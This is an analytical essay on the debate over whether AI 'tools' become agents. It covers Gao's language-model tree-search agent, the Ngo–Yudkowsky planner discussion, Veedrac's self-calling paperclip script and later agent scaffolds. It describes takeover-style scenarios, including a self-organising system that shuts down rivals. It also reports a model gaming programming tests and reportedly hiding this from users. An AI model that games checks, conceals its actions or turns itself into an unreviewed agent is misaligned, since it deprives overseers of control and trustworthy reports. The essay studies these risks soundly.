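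His point about specialisation is true of components but less convincing about products. A shop might choose between a program that drafts replies to refund requests and one that issues the refunds, and both may contain the same predictor. If most shops buy the second program, agents have outcompeted tools in the sense relevant to the economic half of the argument, however little computing power went into the adapter.

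However, Barak's account also implies that if many agents can draw on the same predictor, a future with many agents of similar intelligence and competing aims is more likely than one in which a single agent dominates. He said that this world might not be safer, only different. A commenter objected that a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent, which Barak had already granted, and that competition pushes people to do it. They ended by agreeing that they still disagreed about how much followed from where the intelligence came from.

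### How much of training is reinforcement learning

Barak's figure of 99.9% was a little high even for the first models of this kind. OpenAI reported that InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 it trained to follow instructions in 2022, used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. That is about 1.6% as much, which still counts as a light adapter.

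By 2025 the share of training computation used after pretraining had grown. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 hours of processor time to turn its base model into DeepSeek-R1, which learned by reinforcement to reason at length before answering. The base model had taken about 2.8 million hours, so the later training was roughly 5% of the total. In December 2025 DeepSeek said that the later training of its V3.2 model had used more than 10% as much computation as pretraining. xAI said in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining, which would put the share near one half if the two stages were about equal.

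These figures fit Barak's picture for DeepSeek, where the predictor still took around nine tenths of the computing power or more, but not for Grok 4. Barak had presented his number as a reason to expect tools and agents to keep separate roles, but it described language models at one point in their development.

A training stage's share of the computing power is also a poor measure of its share of the model's intelligence. DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning raised an experimental version of its model from 15.6% to 71.0% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, for a few per cent of the total cost. Barak could answer that this training only brought out abilities the model had already gained by learning to predict text. He may be partly right, since the same training would achieve little with a network that had never been trained on text. But when two stages depend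 on each other, it doesn't make much sense to ask which one the intelligence came from.

The growth of reinforcement learning supports the intelligence half of Branwen's argument, because models trained this way improved by learning from their own attempts. It is weaker evidence for the autonomy half, because a model trained this way on mathematics problems can still work as a tool.

### The 2023 dispute over missing agency

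Some people thought the argument had failed more obviously. In 2023 a commenter on the forum LessWrong wrote that they had followed the debate since Karnofsky raised it, and that the case for agents had almost convinced them. But they said language models had turned out to have surprisingly little agency for how intelligent they seemed, and as far as the commenter could tell, no alignment theorist had predicted this. The commenter would trust the theorists' warnings more if they had a model that made good predictions.

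Branwen replied that language models show an enormous amount of agency, and that events had gone "exactly as predicted". He said that the models write plans when nobody has asked for one, and that people had used them to control robots usefully without extra training. Users had started connecting GPT-3 to other software within weeks, and OpenAI was now letting its models browse the web and run code.

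The critic answered that the two of them might understand agency differently. A language model will use the tools it gets, but it stops after responding to a prompt and shows no drive to change the world to its liking.

Branwen took agency to mean skill at choosing actions, together with people's eagerness to use that skill, while the critic took it to mean goals that a system has without being prompted. Most of their disagreement about the models of 2023 disappears once these meanings are separated, because both descriptions can be true. Branwen had predicted in 2016 that people would turn tools into agents, and people were clearly trying. But it is too strong to say that he predicted "exactly" what happened, because he had also expected tools to be less intelligent, and nothing in his argument suggests that broad knowledge would come years before much ability to act.

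The critic's complaint applies better to anyone who assumed that an advanced AI would come with a goal, as Karnofsky thought the Singularity Institute did. The Institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by November 2023, when its president, Nate Soares, responded to similar complaints in MIRI's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He used "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, to describe what a system does regardless of what it feels. AI systems were still bad at long tasks, such as a large and novel engineering project or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. If the ability to do long tasks goes with wanting, it's no surprise that these systems didn't seem to want much.

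Soares called his own point vague and almost tautological. It is plausible, because anything that finishes a long project has to keep coming back to it after setbacks. But it explains GPT-3's lack of drive only after the fact, and doesn't explain why GPT-3 gained so much knowledge first. A system could also want something in Soares's sense but not in the critic's, if it took a goal from an instruction, pursued it stubbornly for a day, and had no goal the next morning.

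*What is it that you know*, a later forum comment, also objects to the imitation defence itself. It argues that if predicting text taught models the skills of an agent, those skills should have appeared in some model as the models grew. Judging by the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, its author expected them in GPT-4, but GPT-4 looked like a sharper GPT-3.5. This is a fair test, although a negative result means less if people didn't try hard to bring the skills out. If imitation teaches a model only to seem like an agent, and the model has to learn persistence through practice, then Branwen's defence of GPT-3 is weaker, but his original claim that systems learn better by acting is stronger.

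In 2023 a forum writer on the other side made a testable forecast, promising to admit to having been very wrong if, five years later, the most general systems were still basically autocomplete and couldn't take long series of actions without people.

By 2025, when Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, things had moved well away from that outcome. In an online supplement, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, they cite measurements by the research organisation METR showing that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete had been growing exponentially. They also restate the economic case, which is that companies are trying to make AI agentic because users want it and investors are excited about it. Their examples include a January 2025 prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and a Microsoft developer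 conference devoted to the "age of AI agents".

This version is simpler than Branwen's because it doesn't use Amdahl's law or compare the burden of review with the harm from errors. The examples show that large companies were working hard to turn predictors into agents. The examples are weaker evidence of what customers wanted, because Altman and Microsoft had agents to sell.

Yudkowsky and Soares also claim, separately from the economic half of the argument, that AI systems tend to become more driven as companies train them to be more effective. Anthropic found that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem, and some users said that it hid this from them. If Anyone Builds It attributes this behavior to training that rewards a model for any cheating it gets away with. The behavior is closer to what the critic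 of 2023 had found missing, because the model pursued a result by means its users didn't want, although it still started only when a user gave it a task.

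## How to build an agent out of a language model: the 2020 designs

Branwen's essay explains why people would turn tools into agents, but gives no instructions for doing it with a text predictor. Leo Gao, an AI researcher, gave some in *Building AGI Using Language Models*, which he published in August 2020, two months after OpenAI opened its API, and reposted on LessWrong in November. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Gao thought a good enough language model might make a "proto-AGI" possible.

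The basic loop described earlier gets one command from the model and executes it. Gao's agent compares many imagined plans before it does anything.

### The parts of Gao's agent

Gao granted that GPT-3 couldn't pursue a goal by itself. But text describes nearly everything, so a model that predicts it well has to learn a lot about how the world works, while a Go program has information only about the board. Gao called this knowledge a world model. A program can use it by giving the language model a description of a situation and having it continue the text.

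| Part of the agent | What the wrapper gets from the language model |
|---|---|
| Policy | A list of things the agent could do in its present situation |
| World model | What would probably happen after a given action |
| Value function | How much reward a sequence of actions would bring |
| Memory | A summary of what the agent has observed, which the model also prunes to make room |
| Subgoals | Smaller steps that make up a large action |
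| Output | Code, shell commands or keypresses that carry out the step |

Only the goal comes from outside, and Gao used "maximize number of paperclips", AI safety's stock example of a harmless-sounding goal. For the value function, the wrapper might give the model a description of an action, such as going to eBay, sorting the paperclips by price and spending $100 on the first item, and have it predict how many paperclips the agent would own. An action can be as broad as finding the cheapest way to buy paperclips, which the model would split into steps such as checking prices on Amazon. Other software would turn screenshots and web pages into text.

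The wrapper asks the model many small questions, each to list some options or guess one outcome, and combines the answers by Monte Carlo tree search. Asking directly for the best action would be simpler, but Gao doubted that this would work, because the model probably couldn't take account of everything that might happen next. Listing options or guessing one outcome is easier.

### One round of tree search

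Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used, chooses a move by trying out many sequences of moves and recording how well each one turns out. The present situation is the root of the tree, each possible action is a branch, and each branch leads to a new situation with branches of its own. There are too many branches to examine them all, so the program concentrates on those that have gone well so far or that it has hardly tried.

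Suppose Gao's agent has $100 to spend on paperclips and has already finished five rounds of search. All the numbers here are invented.

| First action | Times tried | Average result (thousands of paperclips) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on eBay | 3 | 10 | 13.7 |
| Contact a wholesaler | 1 | 8 | 14.3 |
| Go to a local shop | 1 | 4 | 10.3 |

The score comes from a common formula, which *SYMPHONY* (2026) gives for agents built on language models:

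```
score = Q + c × √(ln N / n)
```

Q is the average result of the action, n is how often the program has tried it, and N is the number of tries for all the actions together. The second term is a bonus for actions with few tries, and c sets its size (5 in this example). A round then has four steps, which *Minibal* (2026) names as selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation:

1. Selection: the wrapper picks the action with the highest score. This is the wholesaler, even though eBay has the better average, because the program has only tried the wholesaler once.
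2. Expansion: the model lists what the agent could do after contacting the wholesaler. It could order at the listed price or ask for a bulk discount, and the wrapper adds both to the tree.
3. Simulation: the wrapper picks the discount, and the model writes what happens next. In this story the wholesaler agrees and the agent spends its $100. The model then estimates that the agent has 14,000 paperclips.
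4. Backpropagation: the wrapper passes this result back up the tree. The wholesaler now has two tries and an average of 11, so its score rises to 15.7, and the next round will start there too.

When the search ends, Gao's agent takes the action with the highest average. If the search ended here, the agent would contact the wholesaler, because that action averages 11,000 paperclips, compared with 10,000 for eBay. The decision changed because of a wholesaler's discount that exists only in text the model wrote.

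AlphaGo's task was much easier. The rules of Go determine exactly which position follows a move. Its value function had learned from finished games, and *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) explains that the function was meant to predict the winner. In Gao's design, one language model guesses both the consequences of an action and the reward. Gao suggested further training if careful prompting was not enough.

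Searching harder can even make things worse. Suppose ten actions would each really yield 10,000 paperclips, and the model's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2,000. The highest of the ten estimates will then average about 13,000. Running more simulations of each action would average out random errors, but not a mistake the model makes every time, such as assuming that wholesalers always give discounts.

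### The assumption about larger models

Gao said that GPT-3 wasn't good enough at modelling the world, and that the assumption most likely to be wrong was that larger models would be much better at it.

The argument for the assumption is based on how a language model trains. At first, the model can improve its predictions most by getting grammar and spelling right. Once those are nearly perfect, it can improve further only by getting subtler things right, such as logical consistency, human behavior, and cause and effect. The limit is the Shannon entropy of language, the unpredictability that remains however good the model is. At that limit, nobody could tell the model's writing from a person's. Gao thought models would most likely get close to the limit, but wrote that nobody knew how close they had to get for the agent to be practical.

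In a footnote, Gao suggested that if a person has to generate N passages of L tokens to get one good one, the model needs to improve by roughly log₂(N)/L bits per token to write that well every time. Branwen had found that, with a good prompt, perhaps one in three to five of GPT-3's passages was worth keeping. If N is 4 and L is 200, the required improvement is only 0.01 bits per token.

A tiny improvement in prediction can make a large difference to the text a model generates. This is encouraging, but it also means that the average quality of a model's predictions is a poor guide to whether its plans are any good. And as long as someone has to pick the best of four passages, the system still depends on a human. Gao's agent would have to pick for itself, using a value function that comes from the same model.

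The model also predicts what people write, which can differ from what happens. By Gao's account, it would approximate what an average person thinks would happen next. That may be good enough for buying paperclips, but an average person's guess isn't much use for a plan nobody has tried. An agent can correct such guesses by acting and looking at the result, an advantage that Gao's post hardly uses.

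Gao called the design more of a thought experiment than something about to happen, though perhaps also the nearest thing to a fire alarm for AGI that anyone would get. One LessWrong reply to *Building AGI Using Language Models* quoted the old joke that in theory there is no difference between theory and practice, but in practice there is. It also mentioned using verbal feedback as a reward for reinforcement learning, which is closer than tree search to what companies did next.

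### Whether a larger GPT would be harmless

In July 2020, a month before Gao's post, a LessWrong writer called orthonormal asked in *Developmental Stages of GPTs* whether a scaled-up GPT could be harmless. GPT-3 was much more capable than GPT-2 but had nearly the same design, so orthonormal suspected that a later GPT might transform the world without any new ideas. One reason to hope that such a model would still be safe is that it would only predict text.

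Some of the discussion was about whether a predictor could start to plan internally. In a follow-up that September, John Maxwell argued that a model could predict the next word better by working out several ways the passage might continue, so training might produce something like a search algorithm inside the network. Alignment researchers call a trained model that runs its own search for ways to meet an objective a mesa-optimizer. Maxwell's argument makes internal planning plausible, but the search he describes is for likely words, and it would take another argument to show that the model would plan for anything outside the text.

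Another forum post, *ASoT Thoughts on GPT-n*, favors the view that GPT-like models are harmless by default. Its author expects them to simulate agents in their text without wanting anything themselves, and notes that treating GPT-3 as an agent doesn't work well. But the author also thinks people could probably get AGI from such a model fairly easily, through reinforcement learning or self-improvement.

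Gao's design makes the first half of that view less reassuring, because the goal is in the wrapper, which picks whichever action gets the most paperclips. Even if the model has no goal involving paperclips, the system will still pursue them, including by methods nobody thought to rule out. So a proof that GPT-N was harmless by itself would provide little assurance about what people could build with it.

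Gao also compared a pure world model to an oracle, and left open whether such a model could take account of the effects of its own answers. If it could, and if many people relied on it, it might be able to make some of its predictions come true. In another footnote, Gao wrote that a strong enough agent might not need a way to act in the world, presumably because people would act on what it wrote. Gao hoped that agents of this kind wouldn't get that strong.

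### What this added to the 2016 argument

Gao's tree search supplies what GPT-3 lacked by Karnofsky's definition, a parameter P to maximise. Here it is the number of paperclips.

But the wrapper could stop there and display the results: 11,000 paperclips from the wholesaler, 10,000 from eBay and 4,000 from the shop, with the imagined steps behind each figure. That would be a tool almost exactly as Karnofsky described it, and more useful than GPT-3 alone. The user could then phone the wholesaler and quickly find out whether there is a discount. Every part of the design except the one in the last row of the table improves the tool as much as the agent.

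Neither Gao nor orthonormal gives much support to the claim that agents outcompete tools. Gao's post offers little support for the economic half of Branwen's argument because it has no figures on what a reviewer costs or how many errors one catches. It also offers little for the half about intelligence, because Gao's agent keeps notes but never changes its parameters. Search may improve the agent's choices, but tools can also use search.

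Gao's real addition was a method and a good reason to think it would take little work to build, since the expensive part, the language model, already existed. Later systems support this. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) prints the complete loop of a working agent in 18 lines of code. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents, the smallest of which, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines. Its results on a standard test of fixing software bugs are in the same range as those of systems about a thousand times larger, though the developers reported these figures themselves and used different models. With so little work required, people were almost certain to try building agents, whether or not anyone would prefer the result to using the model themselves.

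Gao's agent would also have been expensive to run. Suppose each round simulates five steps, and each step takes one call to the model for the action and one for its outcome. The round also takes one call to list the options and another to estimate the reward. This makes 12 calls per round, so 100 rounds take 1,200 calls before the agent does anything, compared with one call in the basic loop.

### How people built agents by 2026

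Later agents kept Gao's design for memory almost unchanged. In seven of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied, a language model summarises the history when the context window is filling up. According to *SWE-Milestone* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code does this at about 80% of a 200,000-token window and OpenAI's Codex at about 90% of 272,000 tokens. An agent called OpenCode gives the model its previous summary with instructions to keep what is still true and remove what is stale, which is what Gao meant by pruning. Summaries can lose information, so Mistral's agent puts the user's earlier messages back in after each one to preserve the original task.

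Later agents also kept the idea of subgoals. Claude Code can split a job among several copies of the model, which research the problem, carry out the solution and check it, while a coordinating copy combines their findings. Later agents kept the idea of turning decisions into code as well. For example, mini-SWE-agent does everything through shell commands, one of the outputs Gao suggested. These are mostly programming agents, so it isn't surprising that they act by writing code.

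Tree search over imagined text is mostly absent from later agents. All eleven agents use some version of the basic loop, and none uses tree search as its main loop. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) looked at 13 open-source programming agents and found two that search a tree. Moatless Tools uses full Monte Carlo tree search, and DARS-Agent uses a simpler kind. Both branch over actual edits to the code instead of imagined ones. They had about 600 and 70 stars on GitHub, compared with 135,000 for OpenCode. Stars measure popularity, and Rombaut deliberately didn't compare performance, so this doesn't prove that tree search works badly.

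One likely reason is that a programming agent can run the tests to find out what an edit does, and undo the edit if they fail, so it has little need to predict a result it can get in ten seconds. Another is that a good value function is hard to build. DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search while developing its reasoning model, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists it among the unsuccessful attempts. Text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves, and DeepSeek found it difficult to train a model to judge the intermediate steps. The company still thought tree search could help a finished model answer questions. Models that reason at length before they act may also do some of the comparison of options that Gao assigned to the wrapper.

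Researchers have had some success with designs close to Gao's. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023), one language model proposes actions and predicts their outcomes, while tree search chooses among them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, report that with this design a model with 33 billion parameters beat GPT-4 on a block-stacking puzzle when GPT-4 reasoned step by step without search. WebDreamer, a system that predicts what each click on a web page would lead to, did better than agents that simply react, according to *World Models* (2026). But Li and colleagues add that it does worse as it looks further ahead, as one would expect if errors build up in the predicted text.

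Giving an agent a way to look ahead isn't enough either. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that many agents, more often those built on larger or more capable models, left a simulator unused even when it would have improved their forecasts. When agents did use the simulator, they often simulated only one possible future or overrode the result with their own overconfident reasoning.

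When developers dropped the tree search, they also dropped P. If a present-day agent pursues an outcome by means nobody specified, the model's training is a more likely cause than the design of the loop.

Imagined outcomes should be most useful where an agent can't undo its mistakes. A programmer can reverse an agent's bad edit, but if the agent buys 14,000 paperclips, the wholesaler may not take them back. Li and colleagues describe systems that predict the result of each action and take the action only if the predicted result is good. Many of the commercial agents instead ask for permission before certain actions, so a person makes the decisions that Gao wanted to leave to the search.

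## How close a written plan is to an executed one: the 2021 and 2022 debates

Gao's planner could either display its best plan or carry it out, and a programmer could switch it from one to the other with very little change. In 2021 and 2022, people who wrote about alignment debated what this implied. Some thought a system that only writes plans is nearly as dangerous as one that acts. A stranger possibility was that a tool might produce an agent in answer to an ordinary question.

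### When the best plan is to use the planner

Stuart Armstrong, who had helped define oracle AI in 2012, described that possibility in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). Suppose someone asks a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the money, energy and influence they have. The tool is also one of their resources. If it is very clever, it may be the most useful one, so a good plan will make heavy use of it. Armstrong concluded that for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and that this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter.

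The plan might not mention an agent. It could be a long series of steps that happens to produce one, or instructions for copying the tool's software into another program. It could also get people to consult the tool constantly and always take its advice, which Armstrong considered an indirect way of making it an agent.

Armstrong's argument doesn't require the tool to want anything, despite the title of his post. A program that ranks plans by their expected results will put turning itself into an agent first if that plan has the best expected results, just as Google Maps puts the fastest route first. Armstrong added that a tool might hide this part of its plan, depending on the preferences its programmers gave it. That is a separate worry, because a tool in Karnofsky's sense has no such preferences.

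But running the tool as an agent is not always the best plan. A planner that accounts for mistakes has to make the same comparison as Branwen's firm, and should recommend removing the reviewer only if the savings outweigh the extra errors. An honest planner built on GPT-3 would often have recommended keeping the reviewer. So Armstrong's argument partly depends on the economic half of Branwen's, except that the tool, not its owner, makes the comparison.

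One reader objected that a tool told to do something and stop wouldn't create an agent, because the agent would carry on. Someone pointed out in reply that the tool can suggest a plan and stop, as instructed, even if the plan turns it into an agent. Another comment in the thread was that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks for the way to Tunbridge Wells. That's true, but Google Maps can only answer with a route, so it couldn't recommend an agent even if an agent were the best way to get to Tunbridge Wells.

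GPT-3 had no such limit, because it could write any text, including computer code. But it wrote likely plans instead of looking for the best one, and in 2020 few documents recommended running GPT-3 unsupervised.

A planner also has to know that it is one of the available resources. Some readers thought the trouble would start with this self-knowledge. One of them imagined a machine with two modules, each for a different type of problem. Its owner asks it to solve a problem of the first type as cheaply as possible, so it sells the other module on eBay, even though the owner may need that module tomorrow. The machine causes trouble without any goal of becoming an agent, because it treats its own parts as resources.

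### Ngo's planner and the line of shell command

Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the question in a long written conversation in September 2021, published that November. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, thought people might be able to build AI systems that understood the world much better than humans do but were much less agentic. He counted GPT-3 as some evidence for this, since it could do various reasoning tasks without being much of an agent. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 was a mass of memorised shallow patterns. He suspected that the lack of agency Ngo found encouraging would keep larger models of the same kind from becoming AGI.

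They were therefore mostly discussing planners far more capable than GPT-3. Ngo first suggested a planner that writes down its plans for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked how this would make it safer. If a superintelligence designs microscopic machines as strings of DNA, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the strings directly to a laboratory or a person retypes them into an email.

Ngo then described a more unusual system, which is given a situation and a goal and writes a plan that leads from one to the other. It works equally well for situations that nobody is in, so a historian could ask it, for example, how Napoleon could have won at Waterloo. Ngo argued that such a system works out how to achieve goals without trying to achieve any itself.

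Yudkowsky granted that a planner that cared only about imagined situations was a coherent idea, and that it would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He doubted that training would reliably produce one. He added that a plan that would kill its readers in an imagined situation might also kill them in the real one. People could also describe the actual world to the planner and ask for a plan, and he thought this would make it as dangerous as the agent Ngo wanted to avoid, even though nothing inside it had changed. He argued that the danger came from "the structure of planning" and not from whether the system cared about reality.

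Nate Soares, the moderator, expected some readers to object that the planner only describes plans, while an agent executes them. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a difference, but wrote that the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from becoming the frightening kind of agent, so people should expect it to be frightening in many ways already.

A shell is a program that runs typed commands. In outline, the three cases are:

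```
plan(imagined situation, goal)            # displays a plan for a situation nobody is in
plan(actual situation, goal)              # displays a plan for the real world
plan(actual situation, goal) | execute    # carries the plan out
```

The two changes are easy to confuse. When Ngo summarised the conversation two days later, he took the one line to mean giving the planner the actual situation. But Yudkowsky was answering Soares, who had asked about execution. Later that month, Yudkowsky repeated the point in a comment on a document by Ngo, writing that an AI that only produces plans becomes an agent when somebody adds a switch that routes its outputs to a motor. On Ngo's reading, the system is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition, since a person can read the plan and refuse to follow it.

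### What the extra line changes

Yudkowsky's remark contains a claim about effort and a claim about danger. The claim about effort is right. Karnofsky's own definition implies it, and the short loops in later agents confirm it.

The claim about danger is only partly right. A tool and an agent that share a planner share any fault in its plans, so a plan that harms whoever carries it out is a problem for both. But the extra line of code that executes the plan adds dangers, such as the agent acting too fast for anyone to intervene. If one plan in 20 is bad, the tool's owner loses a few minutes when a reviewer catches it, but the agent carries it out before anyone has reviewed it.

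Soares gave the best reason to worry about plans themselves. He imagined a plan for founding a technology company that succeeds almost every time anyone follows it. To be that reliable, it would need ways to spot competitors, find their weak points and recover from setbacks. Soares thought such a plan would be scary wherever it came from, because following it would lead to the goal despite obstacles, including people trying to stop it. He added that the same is true when a person and an AI revise the plan together as they go, so having a human in the loop doesn't remove the problem.

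None of this describes GPT-3 well. Soares wrote that GPT-3 couldn't produce a very detailed plan for saving the world, and that a detailed plan from a larger language model would not work because it would recommend impossible actions, ignore circumstances, and include steps that defeat each other. Adding the extra line to GPT-3 would by definition produce an agent, but a bad one.

Ngo thought that even a clever system might be bad at acting over long periods. If it learned to do scientific experiments that take hours or days and was then left running for a month, it might forget what it was doing, much as GPT-3 lost track of a long text, because nothing in its training required a long memory. Yudkowsky answered that abilities can extend well beyond the training. He recalled a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens that could handle about 4,000, and he wouldn't be surprised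 by another factor of ten. Ngo would have been a little surprised, but he assumed it would happen eventually.

A line of code can remove the person but can't give GPT-3 the skill to carry a plan through, and how close GPT-3 was to being a useful agent depended mostly on that skill.

### An infinitely good GPT

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the conversation in January 2022 and tried to connect it to GPT-3. He imagined GPT-∞, which is exactly like GPT-3 except infinitely good at its job. A user could give it the opening of a paper that solves the alignment problem, and it would write the rest. This looks like a safe way to get a superhuman answer from a text predictor.

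But the user could also describe the world's current situation and ask what a malevolent superintelligence did next. GPT-∞ would get every action right. Alexander concluded that GPT-∞ must contain a completely accurate model of a malevolent agent, and would become that agent if that model were connected to an output device. He thought this was what Yudkowsky had meant by one line of shell command.

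Alexander called his own assumptions silly, and one of them leaves unclear what GPT-∞'s "job" is. GPT-3's job was to predict text that people write. No malevolent superintelligence has ever existed, so a document about one is fiction, and the perfect continuation is whatever its human author would have written. Similarly, an infinitely good predictor asked for the alignment paper might correctly predict one with a mistake in it, because most papers that claim to solve a very hard problem are wrong. GPT-∞ would write as a superintelligence only if its job were to work out what would really happen, and GPT-3 wasn't trained to do that.

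The thought experiment works better with a less extreme villain, such as a fraudster. Plenty of text describes how fraudsters write to their victims, so a model that predicts text well can write like one. If a program sends the messages, the system commits fraud, even though the model has no interest in money.

Alexander wasn't sure that anyone would add the missing line. He thought GPT-∞ was less worrying than many imagined superintelligences because it wouldn't try to add the line itself. As he understood Yudkowsky, the fear was that training might add it by accident. If acting as the malevolent agent would earn more reward, enough training could produce a system that does so.

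This could not have happened to GPT-3 in 2020, because no action it took could have improved its score in training. The fear makes more sense for models that learn by reinforcement from the results of their actions. After the conversation, Alexander was convinced that an oracle can accidentally become an agent. He couldn't say whether the chance was 50% or 99%, and nothing in the conversation would have helped him decide.

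### Veedrac's paperclip script

GPT-∞ behaves like a villain because someone asks it to. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), partly a response to Alexander's review, the forum writer Veedrac imagined a user who makes no such request. The user has built a GPT with better intuition than any human who has ever lived, and has good reasons to think it is safe. The model has no wants and keeps no memories. In one step it can think only about as far as a person could in ten seconds, and its training never taught it that it is a particular system in the real world.

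The user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way, and the model replies with a short shell script, which in outline does this:

```
context = the goal, the deadline, and the command that calls the model
ideas   = call the model: context + "list some ideas"
for each idea:
    code = call the model: context + "write code that carries out this idea"
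    run the code
```

Each call starts a fresh copy of the model, which has only the information the script gives it. One copy might suggest ordering from a dozen shops, and another would then write a program that places the orders. Since every copy gets the command for calling the model, the programs they write can call it too. The script picks actions and carries them out without anyone's approval, so it counts as an agent, though a crude one because it never checks whether an idea worked.

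The user asked for something better than buying paperclips, and a program that tries many ideas at once is arguably better. To write this program, the model only had to recognise that language models can turn simple ideas into code. It did not need a hidden motive. In Veedrac's title, the tiger is the ability to find very effective answers, and agents are its teeth because they are often the most effective answer available. If the user forbids the model to call itself, it can recommend calling a different model.

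In the story the user decides not to run the script, but Veedrac considers what might have happened if they had. The script might crash, or it might send thousands of emails and place many unwanted orders. In the worst case, one copy detects that the copies are badly coordinated and writes a program to fix this. Others rewrite the original script, store their results in a shared database and shut down less organised rivals. The result is a rapidly improving system that pursues paperclips at everyone's expense, even though the model that built it did not have that goal.

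### What the model has to know

The script Veedrac printed would do nothing. Veedrac points out that it calls a program named "query-model", which the model made up because it had no information about how the user was running it. The script also misspells a variable name, so even if the program existed, the copies that write the code would never receive the ideas they were supposed to carry out.

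A programmer could fix both mistakes in a minute, but the made-up name shows a limit of learning from ordinary text. Although a model can learn from it that language models exist and can write code, it can't learn what command will start one on a particular person's computer.

One commenter raised a similar objection to the worst case, asking how a copy of the model could notice that it is part of a badly coordinated agent if the model has no conception of itself. Someone replied that the prompt can supply this information. If the prompt describes a system made of many copies of a model, lists the available commands and includes a question about what to do next, a sensible continuation has to take account of all this, whether or not the model believes it. This is a good answer, and later wrappers work in much the same way, with instructions that list the tools the model can use. But somebody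 has to write the first such description, and in the story the model writes it by guessing and gets it wrong.

The worst case also assumes a huge improvement in quality. Veedrac accepts that the underlying model gets no smarter and that nothing in its training selected for answers this good. A thousand copies of a mediocre programmer could just write mediocre programs. Claude Code routinely uses several copies of a model, which shows that the arrangement is useful and needn't run out of control. That isn't strong evidence against Veedrac, however, because the model in Veedrac's argument has better intuition than any human.

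### Why it matters that the user says no

Karnofsky relied on the user's ability to refuse, and here the user does refuse, after reading the script and quickly seeing that it would run programs nobody has checked. The model outputs nothing to persuade the user otherwise. Veedrac concedes that this may count in favour of systems that aren't agents, since an intelligent agent trying to get the user to run the code would make it much harder to refuse.

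But the user could check the script because it was only a few lines long. If it had been 5,000 lines long, the user would have had to trust it or throw it away. Veedrac also imagines a user who only accepts advice about running a paperclip factory. The user approves every step, but the advice leads to machines that can copy themselves, and a single wrong instruction to those machines could then kill everyone. This scenario is closer to Soares's worry about plans than to Yudkowsky's extra line.

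One person's refusal to run such a script also doesn't stop anyone else from running it. Suppose 10,000 people get one and each has a 99.9% chance of refusing. On average, ten of them will run it. That hardly matters if the worst outcome is some unwanted paperclips, but it matters a great deal if one success is enough for a catastrophe.

### Whether agency and optimisation come apart

One reader took the post to mean that the danger comes from optimisation power and that agency is "orthogonal" to it, meaning a system can have any amount of one with any amount of the other. Veedrac called this a reasonable takeaway. Another commenter thought it was clearly false on any sensible definition of the two terms, and complained that the post read more like a story than an argument.

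The critic's reason was that people have to think while they carry out a plan, not just while they make it. The critic therefore thought it misleading to picture a system that works out every step in advance and needs agency only to execute them. The critic also called Yudkowsky's remark misleading, because it is true in the limit of extreme intelligence but confusing about realistic systems.

Veedrac replied that the model in the story produces each action when the script prompts it for one, rather than planning everything in advance. Thinking of a good next action, given what has happened so far, is still different from taking it. The critic admitted not having read the post very carefully but stood by the objection.

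Veedrac is right that choosing actions and executing them are separate in the code, since a programmer can stop a wrapper from executing commands without changing the model. But the critic is right that a system that has never acted will probably be worse at choosing actions. To choose a good tenth action, a system has to deal with the results of the first nine, including its own mistakes. GPT-3 had no practice recovering from its own mistakes, although its training text described other people's.

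### An agent nobody asked for

In the economic half of Branwen's argument, somebody wants an agent because it would save money. The person in Armstrong's and Veedrac's arguments only wants paperclips but gets an agent as part of the answer, and may even have chosen a tool to avoid having one.

The two problems call for different precautions. A law that made companies pay for their agents' mistakes would reduce the economic pressure, but it wouldn't stop a model from suggesting an agent. Limiting the model's possible answers would prevent that. One commenter gave the example of asking for the length of a piece of wood to the nearest atom, where even a perfect answer is a harmless number. Veedrac agreed, but said this was because the question allows so few answers. If the answer could be any program that gets the measurement done, it might be dangerous. Such a limit would have made GPT-3 much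 less useful, because people valued it for being able to write almost anything.

The arguments overlap again when the user reads the script, because the user has to decide whether the time it saves is worth the risk. This is the firm's calculation on a smaller scale. If a wrapper already executes whatever the model writes, the new agent starts running without anyone making that decision. So Armstrong and Veedrac give a careful user of a tool little extra reason to worry, but they give considerable reason to anyone who already runs an agent.

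By 2022, people had already thought of connecting GPT-3 to a terminal without a model suggesting it. Under Veedrac's post, one reader responded to the story of the cautious user with the headline of a hobby project, "Interact with the terminal in plain English using GPT-3". Veedrac replied that GPT-3's code posed no existential risk. The reader agreed and said the comment was about half a joke, but added that if a model ever wrote a script like the one in the story, someone would run it, and someone else might well build a tool that ran it at the press of a button.

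## What users and companies built around GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

People began connecting GPT-3 to the command line soon after the API opened. A terminal takes text and returns text, so a program can send it GPT-3's output. OpenAI had advertised part of the idea. Gwern Branwen lists a "Natural Language Shell" among the examples on the API's original homepage. Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos*, a 2020 newsletter piece, also mentions that the model could turn plain English into commands for Bash, a common shell.

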